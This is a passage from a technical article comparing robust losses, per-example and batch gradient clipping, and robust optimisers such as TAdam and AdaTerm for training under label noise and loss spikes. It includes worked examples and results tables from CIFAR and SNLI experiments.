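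Other variants change how Adam's averages interact:

- **Sign agreement.** Xu describes "cautious" optimisers, which skip a weight's update when its momentum and current gradient have opposite signs. After the −50 in the earlier example, such an optimiser would take one wrong step and skip the next 15.
- **Normalising before averaging.** Patitucci and Mokhtari (2026), in *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients*, prove that this order limits the effect of a single spike, however large. Adam has such a limit too if β₂ exceeds β₁², as it does at the default settings. In the same example, dividing by √v first would reduce the wrong steps only from 16 to 14.
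- **A shorter memory for the scale.** *SCAPE* (2026) describes AdamS, which computes v from the squared momentum and the current squared gradient. With Adam's default settings, it would be back to almost its normal pace 50 steps after the −50.
- **Capping before Muon.** *ROOT* (2025) points out that extreme entries can distort the matrix calculation in Muon, and uses soft-thresholding, which separates out the part of each entry beyond a threshold, to suppress them.

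The loss can spike even when the data are clean. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) shows this happening with Adam on a simple quadratic loss with no noise. As the weight approaches the minimum, its gradients shrink and so does v. The effective learning rate η/√v then grows until the steps become unstable and the loss jumps. The large gradients that follow are correct, because they point back towards the minimum. An optimiser that discounts them as outliers would slow its recovery from an instability caused by its own estimate of the gradient scale.

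## Robust loss or robust gradient descent: how they relate and what each costs

Robust losses and robust gradient methods both change how much each example's gradient counts. Ordinary training averages the gradients in a minibatch of b examples. A defended step uses

(1/b) Σ aᵢ ∇fᵢ(w)

where the weight aᵢ is 1 for an example that the defence leaves alone and closer to 0 for one that it discounts. The defences differ in how they choose aᵢ:

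- A robust loss uses the example's own error, or the probability π_y that the network gives its label.
- A robust risk estimate compares the example's loss with the other losses in the data set.
- Per-example clipping uses the length of the example's gradient.
- Medians and trimmed means compare the gradients of one step with each other, separately for each coordinate in the simplest versions.
- Batch clipping uses the length of the average gradient and gives every example in the batch the same aᵢ.
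- TAdam and AdaTerm also give the whole batch one weight per layer, based on its distance from the recent average.

Batch clipping, TAdam and AdaTerm can reduce the influence of a bad batch, but they cannot change how much each example in it contributes relative to the others. If mislabelled examples contribute 30% of the gradient in every batch, they still contribute 30% after any of these methods is applied.

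### Clipping as a change of loss

For a linear model trained on one example at a time, clipping the gradient is equivalent to changing the loss. A two-class classifier with labels y = ±1 and score w·x has cross-entropy loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m = y(w·x) is positive when the prediction matches the label. The gradient has length (1 − π_y)‖x‖, where π_y is the probability the model assigns to the label, so clipping it at τ caps the factor 1 − π_y at τ/‖x‖. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, showed that the same update comes from a loss that equals cross-entropy until the gradient reaches the cap and is linear in the margin beyond that point. If all inputs have the same length, this loss is a classification counterpart of the Huber loss.

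Such a loss limits the influence of a badly fitted example but never reduces it, because the loss is still convex. As the margin falls, a convex loss can only get steeper or keep the same slope. Menon and colleagues therefore proposed capping a different derivative, the one with respect to π_y. Their "partially Huberised" loss is the one that optimised gradient clipping later combined with a changing threshold. The table gives the size of the derivative with respect to the margin:

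| π_y | Cross-entropy | Huber-like, capped at 0.5 | Partially Huberised, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Menon and colleagues proved that for any cap there is a data set that a straight line separates perfectly, but on which uniform label flips make the best linear classifier under the Huber-like loss no better than guessing. They used a construction by Long and Servedio. In the positive class, a quarter of the examples lie at (1, 0), a quarter at (1/24, 5/24) and half at (1/24, −1/24). The negative class is the mirror image, so the sign of the first coordinate always gives the correct class.

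When 20% of the labels are flipped, the flipped examples at (1, 0) penalise a large first weight, so it stays small. The other two groups are so close to the boundary that a small first weight barely separates them. Raising the second weight helps the group at (1/24, 5/24) a lot and hurts the group at (1/24, −1/24) a little. Cross-entropy is lowest at weights of about (1.6, 3.2), which give the last group a negative score. That group is half the data, so accuracy is 50%. With the derivative capped at 0.27, the best weights are about (3.0, 7.8), and the same half is still misclassified.

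Under the partially Huberised loss, the flipped examples at (1, 0) lose their influence as the first weight grows, so they no longer limit its growth. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, repeated the experiment 500 times with small random variation around each point. At 20% noise, the partially Huberised loss always gave perfect classification, while the other two did no better than chance. They could not exactly reproduce the original figure at its stated noise level of 45%, though their results at that level still favoured the partially Huberised loss.

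Both the negative and the positive results are limited. The construction shows that capping the loss's derivative can fail, but such a cap matches clipping only when all inputs have the same length, and the construction's inputs differ in length. Clipping still cannot be robust in general, because if all the points are shrunk until no gradient reaches the threshold, clipping has no effect and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, which fails. For the partially Huberised loss, the positive result is that under uniform noise, the best classifier for clean data has an excess risk below some constant. But this loss never exceeds 1 + log τ, so its excess risk could not exceed that anyway.

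Clipping whole gradients has one advantage over capping the loss's derivative because it also limits the effect of extreme inputs. Suppose a model with one weight is trained on 10,000 positive examples with x = 1 and 50 with x = −200. At a weight of zero, the two groups' gradients sum to −5,000 and +5,000, so training stops there. Capping the derivative's size at 0.1 changes the sums to −1,000 and +1,000, which still cancel. Capping the size of each example's whole gradient at 0.1 changes them to −1,000 and +5, so the model learns from the majority.

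### Clipping and label noise in deep networks

With more than one example per batch, clipping the average no longer corresponds to any fixed loss, because the factor applied to one example depends on the others. Menon and colleagues tested this version on ResNet-50 with a threshold of 0.1, and Mizrahi and colleagues repeated the test. These are the accuracies, in percent, with 60% of labels flipped uniformly:

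| Loss | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, replication | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 40.6 | 44.0 | 11.4 | 26.7 |
| Cross-entropy, batch clipping | 44.2 | 67.6 | 9.0 | 12.9 |
| Partially Huberised | 72.2 | 73.2 | 18.5 | 24.3 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 60.0 | 53.3 | 29.9 | 40.3 |

In the replication, batch clipping raised accuracy by 24 points on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 14 on CIFAR-100. It also lowered accuracy when every label was correct, from 95.8% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.4% to 23.5% on CIFAR-100. A threshold of 0.1 probably shortens most steps, which would slow both memorisation and useful learning. The network still learned enough on CIFAR-10 despite this, but not on CIFAR-100. If so, the gain on CIFAR-10 came from training less rather than from identifying wrong labels, and a lower learning rate might have had a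 similar effect.

### Fine-tuning without backpropagation

Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, provide the most direct comparison of weighting examples with weighting batches. They fine-tuned language models without backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, which takes a lot of memory. Their method shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction u, then in the opposite direction, and measures each example's loss both times. The difference gives the slope of that example's loss along u:

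sᵢ = (fᵢ(w + λu) − fᵢ(w − λu)) / 2λ

The optimiser averages the slopes and moves the weights downhill along u by that amount. Per-example clipping adds almost no computation, because it caps a single number for each example instead of a vector with one entry per weight.

Averaged over random directions, and for small λ, capping the slopes at c multiplies each example's gradient by

2Φ(c/‖∇fᵢ‖) − 1

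where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. An example whose gradient has length c gets a weight of 0.68, one at 2c gets 0.38 and one at 10c gets 0.08. Ordinary per-example clipping would give 1, 0.5 and 0.1. When c is very small, every example has the same influence, as in a vote.

The main test used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with 355 million weights, on SNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training set had 1,536 examples. Over five random seeds, average accuracy was:

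- 80.9% without clipping
- 82.6% to 83.0% with per-example clipping, for every threshold from 5 to 100 with a matching learning rate
- 81.1% at best with batch clipping
- 81.1% at best with a Winsorised mean, which replaces the most extreme slopes in a batch with the nearest remaining ones

Per-example clipping led to a different solution, rather than only reaching the same one faster. In one comparison, it ended with a higher training loss than unclipped training (0.70 against 0.45) but also a higher accuracy. This can happen because clipping changes the weights of the examples. At a minimum of the ordinary loss, the examples' gradients add up to zero, but after reweighting they generally do not, so training moves away from that minimum. A robust loss shifts the minimum in the same way.

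Gollapudi and colleagues did not see the same gain with ordinary gradients computed by backpropagation. The best accuracy was 87.8% without clipping, 88.2% with per-example clipping and 88.6% with batch clipping. They ran each setting only once, so these differences may be due to chance. They suggest that clipping helps more without backpropagation because it also limits the randomness that u adds, which allows a much higher learning rate. That cannot be the whole explanation, since batch clipping limits the same randomness but helped very little without backpropagation.

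Ordinary per-example clipping sometimes helps a great deal. In the AlexNet experiment by Nobile and Grohs, it gained more than six points over no clipping. AlexNet was trained from scratch, whereas RoBERTa started from weights that already worked well, so it may have had fewer extreme gradients to correct.

Gollapudi and colleagues also mislabelled part of the SNLI training set at random. With 30% of labels wrong, per-example clipping raised accuracy from 68.1% to 73.7%. Clipping affected mislabelled examples more often than others, which supports the idea that it works by reducing their influence. The gain disappeared when half the labels were wrong. The labels would still have been informative at that point if the errors were spread evenly over the other two classes, because the true label would remain the most common one until 67% of labels were wrong.

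### When a bad batch stands out

Whether a defence that weighs whole batches can work depends on how the wrong labels are spread across them. With 30% of labels wrong and batches of 256, the average batch contains about 77 wrong labels, and 95% of batches contain between 62 and 91. With 0.1% wrong and batches of 10, only about 1% of batches contain a wrong label.

In the earlier three-class example, suppose every picture belongs to the first class and the network predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). A right label gives a gradient of −0.02 at the first logit, which raises the score for the true class, and a wrong label gives +0.98. With 30% wrong labels, the optimiser receives a batch average of about 0.28, which varies between batches by only 0.03. Every batch pushes the wrong way by a similar amount, so the average over recent batches is wrong too and no batch looks unusual.

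With 0.1% of labels wrong and batches of 10, nearly all batches average −0.02. A batch with one wrong label averages +0.08, ten standard deviations from the usual value. TAdam could easily discount that batch, but it would also discount the nine correct examples in it. With batches of 256 and the same error rate, 23% of batches contain a wrong label, and a single wrong label moves the average by only two standard deviations.

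However, wrong labels this rare do little damage. They change the gradient over the whole data set from −0.020 to −0.019, so training without any defence would work almost as well. Discounting whole batches helps much more when a rare error can produce an enormous gradient, as a misrecorded measurement can under squared error.

A defence that weights examples individually can work even when the bad batch doesn't stand out. At 30% wrong labels, generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 changes the average from +0.28 to −0.002, which is barely in the right direction. Capping the length of each example's logit gradient at 0.02 changes it to −0.007. Batch clipping shrinks the average but leaves it positive, which is the wrong direction.

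### AdaTerm's comparison of the two families

In the AdaTerm paper, Ilboudo and colleagues list the pros and cons of both approaches. They say that the robustness of robust loss estimation does not depend on batch size, but that the method is usually specific to one kind of problem, usually needs all the available data, and can be unstable and computationally demanding in high dimensions. They describe robust gradient descent as widely applicable, but say that it relies on estimates of the true gradient and that its robustness depends on the batch size and on how outliers are distributed.

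Two of the complaints about robust losses apply only to robust risk estimates such as Catoni's, which requires the losses of the whole data set and can be unstable to minimise. The Huber loss and generalised cross-entropy use only the current example and take about as much computation as the losses they replace. The complaint that robust losses are problem-specific is fair. A Huber loss suits numerical targets, generalised cross-entropy requires class probabilities, and loss correction requires information about how the labels went wrong.

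The table also treats robust gradient descent as one thing. Dependence on batch size is a real weakness of TAdam, AdaTerm and medians, but the weight in per-example clipping depends only on the example's own gradient. In this respect it has more in common with a robust loss than with AdaTerm. A comparison by method is therefore more useful:

| Defence | What it weighs | Extra memory | Effect of batch size | Persistent label noise | Settings to tune |
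|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust loss | Each example | None | None on the weights | Helps with uniform flips, less with patterned errors | Usually one, such as q or τ |
| Robust risk estimate | Each example, against the data set | One loss per example | Needs many losses at once | Little protection | Scale s |
| Per-example clipping | Each example | Up to one gradient per example | None on the weights | Helped below 50% wrong labels in one test | Threshold and learning rate together |
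| Batch clipping | The batch | None | Acts less often on large batches | From +24 to −14 points in one replication | Threshold |
| Median or trimmed mean | Examples or groups | Three gradients or more | Most groups must be clean | Weak once most groups contain errors | Number of groups, or share to trim |
| TAdam and AdaTerm | Each step, by layer | One number per layer more than Adam | Large batches hide outliers | No measurable gain at 10% wrong labels | Degrees of freedom, or their minimum |

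The memory needed for per-example clipping depends on the implementation. Nobile and Grohs point to recent methods that efficiently compute the length of each example's gradient, and they think these methods make the approach practical outside private learning.

Whether a robust loss beats cross-entropy can depend on a single setting. On CIFAR-100, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the partially Huberised loss with τ = 10 did worse than cross-entropy at every noise level. With τ = 50 it matched cross-entropy on clean labels, at 75.4% accuracy, and beat it with 40% wrong labels, by 49.1% to 45.8%. The best value of τ depends on how many labels are wrong, which is usually unknown. For per-example clipping without backpropagation, Gollapudi and colleagues found that, over a wide range, the best learning rate was 0.0005 divided by the clipping threshold. They found no such strict relation with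 ordinary gradients, where many combinations of the two worked about equally well.

### Correct examples that look wrong

All these defences also discount some correct examples. Gollapudi and colleagues measured the cost by dividing an SNLI training set into three groups. About 10% of the examples had labels that they had deliberately changed. Another 15% or so had their original labels but triggered clipping more than 375 times, which is about nine in ten of the times they appeared. The rest were easier. They then trained on different combinations:

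| Training examples | No clipping | Per-example clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Easier only | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Easier and difficult | 80.4% | 81.3% |
| Easier and mislabelled | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| All three | 77.6% | 79.4% |

On this task, discounting difficult examples did not lower accuracy. Without clipping, accuracy was about a point higher when the difficult examples were absent. But some of the difficult examples are probably mislabelled in SNLI itself. One frequently clipped example pairs a sentence about an excavator digging a hole with "a child was there", and the original label marks the second as following from the first. Average accuracy over the test set can also hide a drop on a small group of unusual sentences.

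The drawback was clearer in the model's confidence. Removing the difficult examples raised the share of predictions made with more than about 93% confidence from 23% to 53%, even without clipping. In the main SNLI experiment, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2 percentage points without clipping and 11 to 14 with it. Training on difficult examples normally penalises confident mistakes, and clipping weakens that penalty. This matters when people use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

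The replication on CIFAR-100 shows the harm more directly. With every label correct, the partially Huberised loss with τ = 10 reached 60.6% accuracy, 15 points below cross-entropy. This is the underfitting described earlier, in which the examples that the network learns first soon get about ten times the weight of the rest. In the original experiment the gap was only 0.4 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on other training details.

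Robust gradient methods can do the same kind of harm. In earlier examples, a median over chunks made the updates for a rare word about 16 times too small, and At-Adam avoided a minimum because it discounted the steep gradients around it. The signal a method uses affects which correct examples it discounts. A robust loss discounts those that the network predicts badly, per-example clipping also discounts those with large inputs, and TAdam discounts everything in the same batch as such examples.

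### Combining defences

A robust loss and a robust optimiser might complement each other, because persistent label errors and occasional spikes call for different weights. Menon and colleagues suggest combining their loss, for robustness, with batch clipping, for stable optimisation, but they did not test the combination. Most existing tests of combined defences use two that both modify the loss.

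Wei and colleagues added LogitClip to several robust losses on CIFAR-10. With 50% uniform noise, it raised the accuracy of the partially Huberised loss from 74.1% to 84.6%, but that of generalised cross-entropy only from 85.5% to 85.9%. Plain cross-entropy with LogitClip reached 84.4%, only about two points below Taylor cross-entropy, another robust loss, with LogitClip (86.3%). With class-dependent noise, cross-entropy with LogitClip reached 86.9%, ahead of the partially Huberised loss (85.5%) and generalised cross-entropy (84.2%), both also with LogitClip. The effects of the two defences largely overlap, and combining them can reduce the influence of some examples too much.

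Menon and colleagues also applied their cap to generalised cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels, this raised accuracy by 1.6 points in their experiments and 1.9 in the replication. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise level, the gains were 2.6 and 1.0 points, respectively.

Optimised gradient clipping, by Ye and colleagues, combines features of both families. It weights each example by its own π_y, as a robust loss does, but the weight also depends partly on other examples, because the changing clipping threshold relies on an estimate of which losses come from wrong labels.

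Ilboudo and colleagues' test of AdaTerm on mislabelled images came closest to combining the two families, because they trained every optimiser with label smoothing. But they did not repeat the runs without smoothing, so we cannot tell whether smoothing left the robust optimisers little to correct or whether those optimisers could not correct scattered label errors even without it.

A proper test would compare all four combinations of an ordinary or robust loss with an ordinary or robust optimiser, on the same noisy data. Each combination would need its own tuning, because a robust loss changes the size of the gradients. With 100 classes, generalised cross-entropy at q = 0.7 starts with gradients about 25 times smaller than those of cross-entropy, so a clipping threshold chosen for cross-entropy might never take effect.
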